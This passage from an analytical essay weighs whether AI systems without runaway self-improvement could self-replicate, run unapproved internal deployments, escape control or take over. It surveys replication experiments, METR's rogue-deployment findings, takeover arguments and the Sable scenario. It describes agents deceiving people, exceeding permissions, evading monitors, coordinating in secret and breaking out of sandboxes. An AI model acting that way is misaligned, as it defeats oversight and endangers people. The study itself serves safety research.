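Growth stops at 5,000 copies. Together they take in about $180 million a year, not far below METR's figure, and spend all of it on servers. An AI raising money for something else would do better to stop at 2,500 copies, where total profit is highest.

A shortage of chips also slows growth, by raising the cost of running each copy. If that cost rises by a quarter, the original doubling time of 42 days becomes 83 days. If it rises by half, growth stops, no matter how many customers are left.

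Shutdowns also affect how fast the population grows. With a 42-day doubling time, it gains about one copy for every sixty each day, so people can shrink it by shutting down copies faster than that, even if they can't find every copy at once. If they shut down 3 per cent of the copies a day, the population would halve roughly every seven weeks, although the last copies would probably be the hardest to find.

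An AI that takes over other people's machines doesn't have to pay for them, so it can spread without earning money. Its growth depends on how many machines it can get into and how well it runs on them.

### From RepliBench to self-copying programs

RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, tests each step of AI self-replication separately. Its tasks cover getting money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a protected system, setting up a working copy elsewhere, and keeping that copy running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models it tested in the third quarter of 2025 did best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to set up copies and keep them running.

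AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without being told. The tasks are simplified, and a model that can do each step separately may still fail when it has to do them all in a row. If an AI has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of ten steps and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete all ten only about 35 per cent of the time.

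Later experiments therefore tested longer sequences. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reported tests by the research group Palisade in which an AI agent had to break into another computer and start a working copy of an agent there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts, and the later Opus 4.6 in 81 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 0 per cent, and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent.

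The Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen, an open-weight model that anyone can download, rather than copies of themselves. Any further spread depended on Qwen, which succeeded in 6 to 33 per cent of attempts depending on the version, so a strong AI could start such a chain, but a weaker one would have to continue it. The target computers were also deliberately vulnerable, and real networks often have better protection, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. The jump from 6 to 81 per cent is good evidence that models are improving quickly at this kind of task, but 81 per cent is not an estimate of how often they would succeed against a well-run company.

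In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) describes a prototype virus, built by a group led from the University of Toronto, that runs its AI on the graphics chips of the computers it infects, so it doesn't need rented servers. The virus uses this AI to work out how to infect more computers.

Such chips are expensive, and their owners tend to watch them. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026) whether an AI could spread across cheap household devices instead. They concluded that small models may be only months away from doing so.

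One of their experiments tested whether the hardware could run a useful model. They split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters (weights) across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory to hold it. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. At that speed, a million boxes in groups of 15 would produce about 26,000 tokens a second in total, which a few data-centre servers could probably match. So a replicator of this kind could infect an enormous number of devices and still do very little thinking.

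The other main experiment tested whether an AI could spread between devices. The researchers put an AI on one of eight simulated devices and told it to set up working copies on the rest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. The far smaller models meant for cheap devices could do many of the steps but couldn't yet combine them to finish the job. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

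Small models also did better when earlier copies left them notes. Their success rate at setting up a working model on a device rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. If the notes held only facts about the devices, the AI was still bounded, but anyone who had tested only the first copy would have underestimated the later ones.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, argues that copies that hide better or earn more money will outnumber the others, much as in natural selection. Selection has less effect when the copies have identical weights, but they can still differ in their notes, their instructions and where they run. After enough generations, the survivors could be much harder to remove than the original without being any smarter.

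Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the Anthropic experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers used their own software to start the AI and told it to spread, and the target devices required no password. Zhou and Freeman had acknowledged the missing password and called their results an upper bound. Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown an AI spreading by itself through real homes. But his objection is a weaker reason to ignore the result, because many cheap devices are badly protected and a person could tell an AI to spread.

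Small models are also still unreliable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer and gave it a list of three devices it could control. It followed its rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and didn't exist.

The Anthropic researchers expect a replicator on household devices to double only every few days, which is slow for a computer worm but far faster than the paying population in the example above. It would be hard to stop because it has no central point to switch off. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to secure devices but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

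None of these programs has escaped and kept itself going outside a laboratory. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes AIs breaking into other people's systems and AIs breaking out of their own confinement from full escape. The first two had happened by October 2026, but full escape was still hypothetical.

### Unauthorised deployments inside AI companies

An AI could run unapproved copies of itself without leaving its developer's computers. AI companies use thousands of agents for their own work, on some of the largest collections of chips in the world. An agent that secretly started other agents there wouldn't need to rent chips or steal its own weights.

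METR examined this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the unedited text of their reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored the models. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of agents that keeps working on its own when nobody has approved it or knows about it. It assessed whether the companies' agents were able to start one, whether they had a motive to, and whether they would get the chance.

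METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that this means the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

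In 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* estimated that GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take humans a little over two hours, and treated tasks of several weeks as roughly the level that autonomous replication requires. By early 2026, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days, and in some cases several weeks, when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program. But METR found them much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. An AI needs all of these to survive once people are looking for it, so the length of the tasks it can complete is a poor guide to whether it could keep a rogue deployment running.

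The evidence on motive was mixed. On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces this to training that rewards models for aggressively solving whatever problem they face, or for convincing people that they have. An agent might likewise start extra copies of itself just to get more computing power for its task. Outside artificial tests, METR knew of no case of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power. A deployment that exists only to finish a task may be easier to end than one set up to last, but METR's finding about what agents had the means to do would apply to both.

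The companies' monitoring also helped by catching many instances of bad behaviour, though its quality varied. The most advanced models still had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so a monitor that read the text had a good chance of spotting a plan.

METR's conclusions depend on the cooperation of the companies it was assessing. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information, and they could remove private details from the report. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. It stands by its findings, which were not particularly comfortable for the companies. The findings cover only one month. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

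### What limits this kind of growth

A population of copies becomes more visible as it grows. In the example, 5,000 copies pay server providers $500,000 a day, and thousands of fraud victims complain to their banks. A large model's weights can also fill hundreds of gigabytes, so copying them to a new machine creates network traffic that the machine's owner can notice. It may be hard to stop an AI from committing fraud, but it is easier to stop it from buying computing power with the proceeds, because a fairly small number of companies sell most of the advanced chips and rent out most of the large data centres, and they can ask who their customers are.

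An AI can avoid some of this attention by staying small or by using devices that nobody watches, but then it has little computing power. That makes it much easier for a rogue AI to survive somewhere than to hold a large share of the world's chips. (Removing every last copy of a widely spread AI is a separate and harder problem.)

Competition from other AIs also limits how much an escaped AI can earn from honest work. If it can earn $150 a day by programming, and running it costs $100, then any company with an equally good model can offer the same work for $110. Competition pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing power, and the profit that pays for new copies disappears. A legitimate company also has better chips, usually a better model, and no need to hide.

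Crime is more promising for a rogue AI. It would face less competition, because most companies won't let their models commit crimes, and stolen computing power costs nothing. But banks and security firms also use AI, and their AI keeps improving. An AI of fixed ability would have to keep deceiving them with the skills it had when it escaped.

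## Whether a bounded AI could overpower humanity

A bounded AI could plausibly kill millions of people before anyone stopped it. Taking control of the world is much harder, because the AI would have to beat people who resist it and then either keep them working or manage without them. Several writers have argued that an AI could take control without an intelligence explosion. Their arguments are strongest where people give the AI the resources it lacks.

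### Decisive and major advantage

An AI has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage once it is able to take over the world, whether or not it tries. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), the researcher Kaj Sotala proposed a lower standard called a major strategic advantage, which is a level of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". A catastrophe here means serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths.

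Suppose an AI starts an epidemic that kills 50 million people. Power station workers fall ill or stay at home, the grid fails, and the AI's servers shut down two weeks later. The AI had a major advantage but never a decisive one. A government that had prepared only to make sure the AI lost in the end would have succeeded without preventing any of those deaths.

An AI could gain a major advantage without superhuman intelligence. Sotala points out that anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war. An AI of ordinary ability could be equally dangerous if it had the right access.

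Sotala argues that rivals could make it sensible for an AI to attack before it has a decisive advantage. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking over if it acts now and a 50 per cent chance if it prepares for three years, but there is a 90 per cent chance that another AI will act first in that time and ruin its plans. Waiting then gives it only a 5 per cent chance overall, so it does better to act now, even though it will probably fail. Sotala calls one version of this "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which weak AIs do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Such attacks could also leave governments less able to deal with the next AI.

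### Mennen's two thresholds

Alex Mennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, questioned the usual assumption that an AI would improve itself first and gain power afterwards. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI can start an intelligence explosion once it is sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI.
2. An AI has a decisive strategic advantage once it is sufficiently better than humanity at shaping the world to suit its goals.
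3. Some mental tasks are much harder for AI than for people, and others are much easier, so an AI's skill at one task says little about its skill at another.
4. Nothing therefore guarantees that an AI will cross the first threshold before the second.

In 2017 AI was not yet good at programming AI, so Mennen would not have been very surprised if this proved exceptionally hard for AI. Taking over the world might be exceptionally hard too, but Mennen saw no strong reason to be confident that it was harder than programming AI. An AI might find a weakness in human society that no person had thought of. It might also be so good at some other kind of engineering that its machines outcompeted people.

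Mennen claimed only that the order was open, and the evidence since then favours the usual order. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code and has probably helped double the company's pace of progress. METR found that the companies' best agents were still weak at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. This pattern makes sense because a company can train a model on millions of programming problems with checkable answers, but has no comparable way to train it to seize power.

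Gaining power is also harder because people resist. When an AI looks for a better training method, no opponent is trying to stop it. A failed experiment uses some computing time, and the company pays for the next attempt. When an AI tries to gain power, its opponents hide information and change their plans, and a failed attempt warns them. The AI also has to beat far more people than the few thousand researchers it must outdo to cross the first threshold. To cross the second, it has to outdo everyone who would oppose it, together with their armies, police forces and AI systems.

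The second threshold also rises and falls with the strength of the defenders. In an online discussion, the writer Clara Collier called world takeover "a two-place function", meaning that it depends on how people and other AIs respond as well as on the AI's own ability. She expects a wide range of ability in which an AI surpasses human experts but still can't take over by itself.

But people resist only what they recognise as a threat, and they may give an AI power willingly. Sotala lists reasons developers might free an AI, such as profit, competition, crime, a belief that it deserves freedom, or confidence that it is safe. An AI could also gain control while still confined. If a company's AI adviser has never been wrong, managers may be afraid to overrule it, and the company will do whatever it recommends.

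Part of Mennen's argument also holds if AI becomes able to improve itself first. An AI that could build a better AI, but couldn't give it the same goals, might decide not to, for the reasons in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. It would then remain bounded by choice, but could still seek power in other ways.

Mennen conceded that an AI without an intelligence explosion would have a smaller lead over people and be more likely to fail. It would also gain power more slowly, so several AIs might gain an advantage over people without gaining one over each other.

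### Attack and defence

Sotala had argued in 2016 that a small margin might be enough. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, he wrote that an AI needs only one form of attack that overcomes humanity's defences. It could be ordinary at most other things, so the dispute about how far AI can rise above human level might be irrelevant. In his example, an AI is very good at biological warfare and moderately good at logistics and production. It releases deadly plagues, then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned buildings.

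The argument relies on attack being easier than defence. Sotala takes this from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who observes that attackers usually exploit new technology sooner than large institutions can, and that defenders have to succeed every time. If a defence stops 99 per cent of attacks, an AI that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

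Schneier added that society has usually won anyway, because attackers couldn't do enough damage to destroy the system beneath it. A successful attack on one target falls far short of control of the world. A rogue AI would also have to defend the secrecy of its plans, so the imbalance between attack and defence, which favours a quick attack, works against a takeover that needs years of preparation. An AI with a 1 per cent chance of exposure each week would have only about a 35 per cent chance of staying hidden for two years.

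How large an advantage the AI needs also depends on its goals. Sotala compares an AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible with one that wants to make the people now alive happy. The first could accept any number of deaths, but the second would have to find a gentler way to take over, which would probably demand more skill.

The AI's dependence on human industry is a more serious obstacle. People provide the electricity, cooling and replacement parts its chips need. Sotala therefore adds that an AI with a destructive plan has to be able to rebuild afterwards. Weapons also differ in precision. A plague may kill the technicians who keep the AI running, whereas a gun harms the people it is fired at. An AI that could harm its opponents without harming its suppliers would have less reason to hold back.

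At present, this dependence is probably the best reason to doubt that a bounded AI could take control by force. One of Sotala's readers pointed out that this reason will weaken as people automate power stations, mines and factories.

Dependence on industry is also a poor defence against an AI that expects to lose, though it protects people much better against one seeking a decisive advantage. If people are about to shut an AI down, it may attack before it knows whether it could rebuild, because even a small chance of survival is better than none. Such an attack might kill millions of people even if it gave the AI no chance of lasting control.

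### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky imagined AIs that could do roughly what a person working remotely can do, and asked how many of them there could be. He based the calculation on a report by Cotra about how much computing power such an AI might need:

- Training the AI takes 10^30 operations.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second.
- The computing power used for training could therefore run copies for a total of 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
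- A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so that is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year.

That would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thought the AIs could then earn enough to buy more hardware, and that their numbers might reach billions.

Two of his assumptions look different now. The first is how much computation training takes. He assumed 10^30 operations for human-level AI, thousands of times more than the largest training runs of 2025, which took somewhat more than 10^26, and AI can already do a lot of skilled work. If human-level AI takes much less computation to train than he assumed, it will arrive sooner, but the chips that trained it will run fewer copies.

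The second is the cost of running a copy. Karnofsky wrote before the arrival of reasoning models, which do better when they use more computing power on each answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* explains that this shift reduces the number of copies a company can run when it first finishes a new model. The essay *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* suggests that leading models would cost about a thousand times more to run than people had expected.

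The table repeats the calculation with a thousandfold change in one or both figures.

| Operations to train the AI | Operations a second to run one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 320 million |
| 10^30 | 10^17 | 320,000 |
| 10^27 | 10^14 | 320,000 |
| 10^27 | 10^17 | 320 |

The first row is Karnofsky's case. The last row is probably too low for a leading company, which owns more hardware than it uses for one training run and keeps making its models more efficient.

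Another approach starts from the hardware that companies have. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in October 2025 that a company like OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 7 million human workers. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million, so Karnofsky's figure is at the very top. The estimate counts only tasks that AI can already do, and AI still can't replace most workers completely.

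AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives a higher figure. It expects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of an AI at 50 times human speed, using only 6 per cent of the company's computing power. Together, the copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people. But these AIs are superintelligent and benefit from large gains in efficiency, so the forecast describes the result of an intelligence explosion, not a population of bounded AIs.

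According to the LessWrong essay *Counting AGIs*, a hundred million AIs as productive as typical American workers would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce. Seven million would be more like the workforce of a medium-sized country. They could be formidable if they all worked on one plan, but they would not rival the rest of the world in numbers.

The calculation also assumes that the AIs can use the company's chips, whereas a bounded AI starts with modest resources. Karnofsky described two ways to close that gap. In one, people create the huge population of AIs themselves because it is profitable, and put them to work throughout the economy and perhaps in the armed forces. The AIs behave well until they have a real chance of winning. They also set up a "headquarters" where people can't easily shut down their servers. Human allies might rent the property for them, or the AIs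 might falsify the records of what a company's computers are doing.

In the other scenario, people run very few human-level AIs, but one of them breaks into some servers, makes copies of itself, recruits a few people and starts to buy computing power. Only this AI is bounded in the full sense. It would face the limits on growth described earlier, such as competition for customers. The argument that AIs could overpower humanity through their numbers is therefore much stronger when people are already running many of them.

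### Secret coordination and AIs on the human side

A takeover by millions of AIs requires all of them to keep the plan secret. If each of a million copies had a one in 100,000 chance of revealing it, about ten would. Because the copies share the same weights, any copy that revealed the plan would also show the developers what to look for in the others.

On the other hand, identical copies might not need to communicate much. Each could work out what the others would do, much as two people who have lost each other in a shop might both go to the entrance. A monitor that reads messages between AIs would find little evidence of such a plan. It would be more likely to detect one by reading the AIs' written reasoning, as long as the AIs still had to reason in words.

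Karnofsky expected some warning signs but doubted that people would act on them in time. He compared the AIs to a discontented population that mostly avoids hopeless uprisings but moves quickly once it sees a chance to win. One reader replied that civil wars divide people, but almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so would have reason to unite against it. The reader admitted that humanity's record of uniting against global problems is far from perfect.

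People would also have AIs of their own. If many companies and governments have equally good models, a rogue AI has no advantage in intelligence over the AIs looking for it. Karnofsky accepted that this would help against many threats, but not if the AIs had more in common with one another than with people and joined forces. He thought such an alliance reasonably likely because companies develop their models in similar ways. But even a small difference in goals might set powerful AIs against each other, and he acknowledged that the answer was unclear.

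Whether most AIs would stay loyal to the people who run them is probably the most important uncertainty about whether bounded AIs could take over. A rogue AI would be heavily outnumbered by AIs of similar ability if most stayed loyal, but if most changed sides, people's own AI systems would become the largest part of the threat.

### The Sable scenario

Sable, the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gains power before it can safely improve itself. SuperSummary's study guide to the book describes the plot in detail.

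A company called Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to solve hard math problems. Sable spends part of the run improving its methods of thinking, and its thoughts change so much that the company's monitoring no longer detects plans to escape. It then influences its own further training, as described earlier, so that later copies will continue its plan. Galvanic sells access to Sable to other companies. Copies running there steal Sable's weights and obtain 2,000 chips through some mix of theft, fraud and blackmail.

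The escaped Sable tries to improve itself but finds it can't do so safely. Further training would change its goals, and it doesn't understand itself well enough to redesign itself by hand. Instead, it breaks into Galvanic and replaces the weights of a smaller model, Sable-mini, with weights of its own design. Galvanic then releases Sable-mini to the public. Over the following months, copies of Sable-mini earn money as freelancers, run scams and befriend lonely people. Sable also sabotages rival AI companies, but it can't reach some military laboratories, and it fears that one of them will build a competitor.

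Sable designs a virus to weaken people without losing the workers who keep its computers running. Infection feels like a mild cold but causes several cancers about a month later. Finding a cure for each patient takes an hour of AI computing, so people devote all the world's AI chips to Sable-mini. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, and people build robots to replace the dead. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own thinking well enough to improve itself, and rapidly becomes superintelligent.

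Sable is an imperfect example of a bounded AI because it improves its thinking during the first night and its 2,000 chips are more than modest resources. But for most of the three years it doesn't become much more intelligent in general, and by the end people depend on it for medicine and labour. Sable has in effect already won before the intelligence explosion happens.

Sable depends on human industry, so it uses a virus that doesn't kill everyone at once and that gives people a reason to build the machines that will replace them. The plan is weak because it needs many difficult steps to succeed. Biologists told Collier they were extremely sceptical that anyone could do such bioengineering without many rounds of slow laboratory experiments.

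### Why Sable has no equals

Sable has no rival of equal ability at the start. Scott Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, objects that the story relies for this on an invented technique called parallel scaling, which makes Sable much smarter when it runs on more chips. He thinks this departs from what more moderate researchers expect, which is that many competing AIs will gradually improve over several years. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, similarly argues that gradual progress would give people many chances to catch dangerous AIs, and that the book doesn't justify the sudden jump its argument depends on.

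AI in Context's video version of the story offers a partial reply. It leaves out parallel scaling and has Sable run as many separate copies, more like today's models. The plot still works without parallel scaling, but Sable needs to be far enough ahead that no other AI stops it.

In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AlphaGo and ChatGPT were each almost alone in their class when they came out, and that a small difference in ability can have a very large effect. They also admit that a story with one AI was easier to write, and think the outcome would be much the same if a group of AIs took power together.

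The examples support only a short lead. According to the same page, other companies later caught up with ChatGPT, whereas Sable's plan takes three years. The claim about groups assumes that the AIs would cooperate against people, an uncertain assumption that Karnofsky also makes.

*Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* acknowledges that the carelessness of Galvanic and of humanity is "one of the weakest points in the story". A sufficiently cautious company would have shut Sable down at the first warning signs. But it argues that real companies already ignore warning signs, and that somebody will eventually make a mistake if companies keep building smarter AIs.

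*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* doesn't present Sable's slow rise as the most likely course of events. It explains that the scenario was chosen to be especially slow and comprehensible, and that Galvanic could plausibly have told Sable to improve itself as much as it could. Extra time might help people prepare. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* suggests that governments could require laboratories that make DNA to check for dangerous sequences, and that people could make the internet much more secure.

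Alexander also thinks the hacking and the virus are largely unnecessary, because people would put AI in charge of much of the economy anyway for ordinary commercial reasons. This seems a more plausible way for a bounded AI to gain resources than a long series of secret crimes. It would also give people some control over how much an AI gets, at least at first.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

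An AI might also gain a decisive advantage because the company that built it is far ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that this could happen even if AI improves gradually. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

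The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress became 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give as much advantage as a 30-year lead had, and if it became 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that size.

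Kokotajlo then explained how a company could keep its lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. If every company can use all published ideas but the leader keeps its own discoveries secret, the leader has both. Spies might steal some of its secrets, but not necessarily fast enough for rivals to catch up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, but still took four more years to build its own.

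Kokotajlo later added a note that the argument "made a big mistake". The mistake was to equate a lead in ideas with a lead in time, which is correct only while the pace of progress stays constant.

Suppose the world produces 10 important ideas a year, and a 30-year lead, or 300 ideas, is enough for conquest. A company that is three years ahead has 30 secret ideas. If progress then becomes ten times faster, the world produces 100 ideas a year, and a three-year lead is enough for conquest, as the original argument claimed. But the company still has only 30 secret ideas, so it is now less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need 300.

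Kokotajlo compared the companies to two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If both accelerate in the same way, the distance between them grows but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of their acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the time gap shrinks. Published research is like the wind because it speeds up both the leader and its competitors.

The correction weakens the argument but does not refute its conclusion. A company could keep its lead if it did a large share of the important research itself, and Kokotajlo suggested that 30 per cent at the start might be enough. Research might also speed up more than theft and leaks do. Most of the researchers in the interviews described earlier expected companies to increasingly keep their best research models to themselves, in which case less of the progress would be shared. Kokotajlo also thought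 that a company, or the AIs controlling it, would be more likely to gain power over a government through lobbying and political activism than to fight a war against it.

For an AI that has escaped and can't improve, the same arithmetic is much less favourable. It develops few new ideas while everyone else keeps developing them, so the faster others progress, the sooner they catch up. If an AI escapes with a six-month lead, its pursuers might catch up in three months if their progress doubles in speed. Its best chance of taking over may therefore come early, when it has the fewest resources, which is another reason it might attack before it is ready.

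## Which capabilities make an AI dangerous

An AI that attacks early, with few resources, has to rely on whatever it does best. Sotala uses the term "crucial capability" for an ability that could give an AI a major or decisive advantage even if the AI is ordinary at everything else.

Arguments about superintelligence tend to leave out which abilities matter, because an AI that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at hacking. The idea of crucial capabilities raises that question. It also answers the common objection that "superintelligence" is a confused idea because intelligence consists of many separate skills. If the skills are separate, an AI can be far ahead of people in the two or three that matter and behind in the rest.

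How skilled an AI has to be to be dangerous depends on the defences it meets. Suppose an AI finds a new way into a company's network every 30 days. If the company's engineers close each hole within three days, the AI can get in about a tenth of the time. If they take 60 days, it always has about two ways in. The AI is equally skilled in both cases, so nobody can tell how dangerous it is from a test of its skill alone.

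The main capabilities that could make an AI dangerous fall into three groups. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and the manipulation of people let an AI do harm. Secrecy, spreading and running without human maintenance let it keep operating. The third group is self-improvement, which does neither directly but can strengthen all the other capabilities.

### Cyberattack

People can usually repair the damage from a cyberattack. A bank can restore its records and a factory can restart its machines, though people may die in the meantime if the target is a hospital or a power grid. The worst cases in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

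Hacking is probably useful to a rogue AI mainly as a way to get other things. Stolen passwords give it chips and money it would otherwise have to earn, and stolen email gives it material for blackmail. Hacking also threatens containment directly, because most of the barriers around an AI are software.

The High and Critical levels that OpenAI uses for self-improvement also apply to cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that the company has rated Critical there. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

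- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a person gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's experts tested Astra on real software in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used web browser, although that version turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it started with an ordinary user's account on a well-protected operating system and found a way to gain full control of the machine within 12 hours.

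Despite its Critical rating, Astra showed limits in security tests. Irregular, a security company that tested it for OpenAI, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In a set of shorter exercises, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws but only 52 per cent of the time at avoiding detection. If it avoided detection at the same rate in real intrusions, it would get through five in a row unnoticed about 4 per cent of the time.

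A rating also doesn't show whether a model would attack anyone unprompted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats this as a danger separate from criminal use. It has already happened once, when agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later gave models the hardest tasks from that test in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI warns that a clean result in tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. Anyone who stole the weights could also retrain the model to behave differently.

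Anthropic has reported similar findings, though it has no rating called Critical. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes them as the company's strongest cybersecurity models at the time. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 read files it was not supposed to reach by using a flaw in the software that confined it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

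The same skill helps defenders. OpenAI reports the flaws that Astra finds to the people who maintain the software, and plans to widen access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities for defensive work. An escaped AI that can't improve would therefore have its best opportunities in the first weeks, before defenders with similar models had fixed the flaws it could find. How much this helps depends on how quickly people install the patches, and many hospitals and utilities are slow to do so.

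### Biological weapons

An epidemic can keep killing after people switch off the AI that planned it. But skill in biology isn't enough to start one. An AI without a body needs people or robots to do the laboratory work, money or persuasion to get their help, and enough secrecy that nobody stops the work.

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish between help with known weapons and help with new ones. OpenAI rates a model High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or could complete the whole engineering process without people. It treats GPT-6 Astra as High. Anthropic's two levels are similar. As a precaution, it assumes that Mythos 5.1 has reached the lower level, at which a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background. It judges that Mythos 5.1 has not reached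 the higher level, at which a model could substitute for the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

Models now do better than most experts on some written tests. On one set of questions about problems in virology experiments, 36 virologists averaged 22 per cent and Astra scored 56 per cent. Astra passed OpenAI's guideline score on three of the four tests for the High level when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. It fell short on all four tests for the Critical level, which measure how well a model predicts the behaviour of biological systems. Good written answers are also not enough to make an experiment work, because that takes practical skill that people mostly learn in the lab.

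Anthropic asked specialists to work with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, the score for advice comparable to a world-leading specialist's. The reviewers found that some figures were wrong by a factor of ten or more and others were guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them into the next step.

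That last finding matters a lot for a rogue AI. The companies' tests mostly concern people who have a plan and want a model's help, whereas a rogue AI would have its own plan and recruit people to help. It would probably choose people who didn't understand what they were doing, because they would be the least likely to notice its mistakes. The closest match to this case in the companies' rules is OpenAI's condition that a model can complete the whole process alone, which Astra doesn't meet.

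Models are nevertheless narrowing the gap between ordinary biologists and specialists. In one exercise, Anthropic had small teams use Mythos 5.1 to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant disease specialists, and one general team beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

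Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, improved on this only modestly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the model is very good at reviewing research and analysing data but bad at judging how new an idea is. In an exercise with a 16-hour limit, graders estimated that teams without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results, but no plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below Anthropic's higher level, but doubts that this testing would give advance warning of the model that crosses it, since Anthropic has not made clear what result would count.

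### Manipulation of people

An AI could use manipulation to recruit the helpers it needs for a biological attack and to delay the people who would otherwise switch it off. Manipulation alone is slow and unreliable, because people change their minds, discuss what they've been told with friends, and eventually ask to meet in person. An AI with money can avoid much of this by hiring people for jobs that look ordinary, so it may not need to be exceptionally persuasive.

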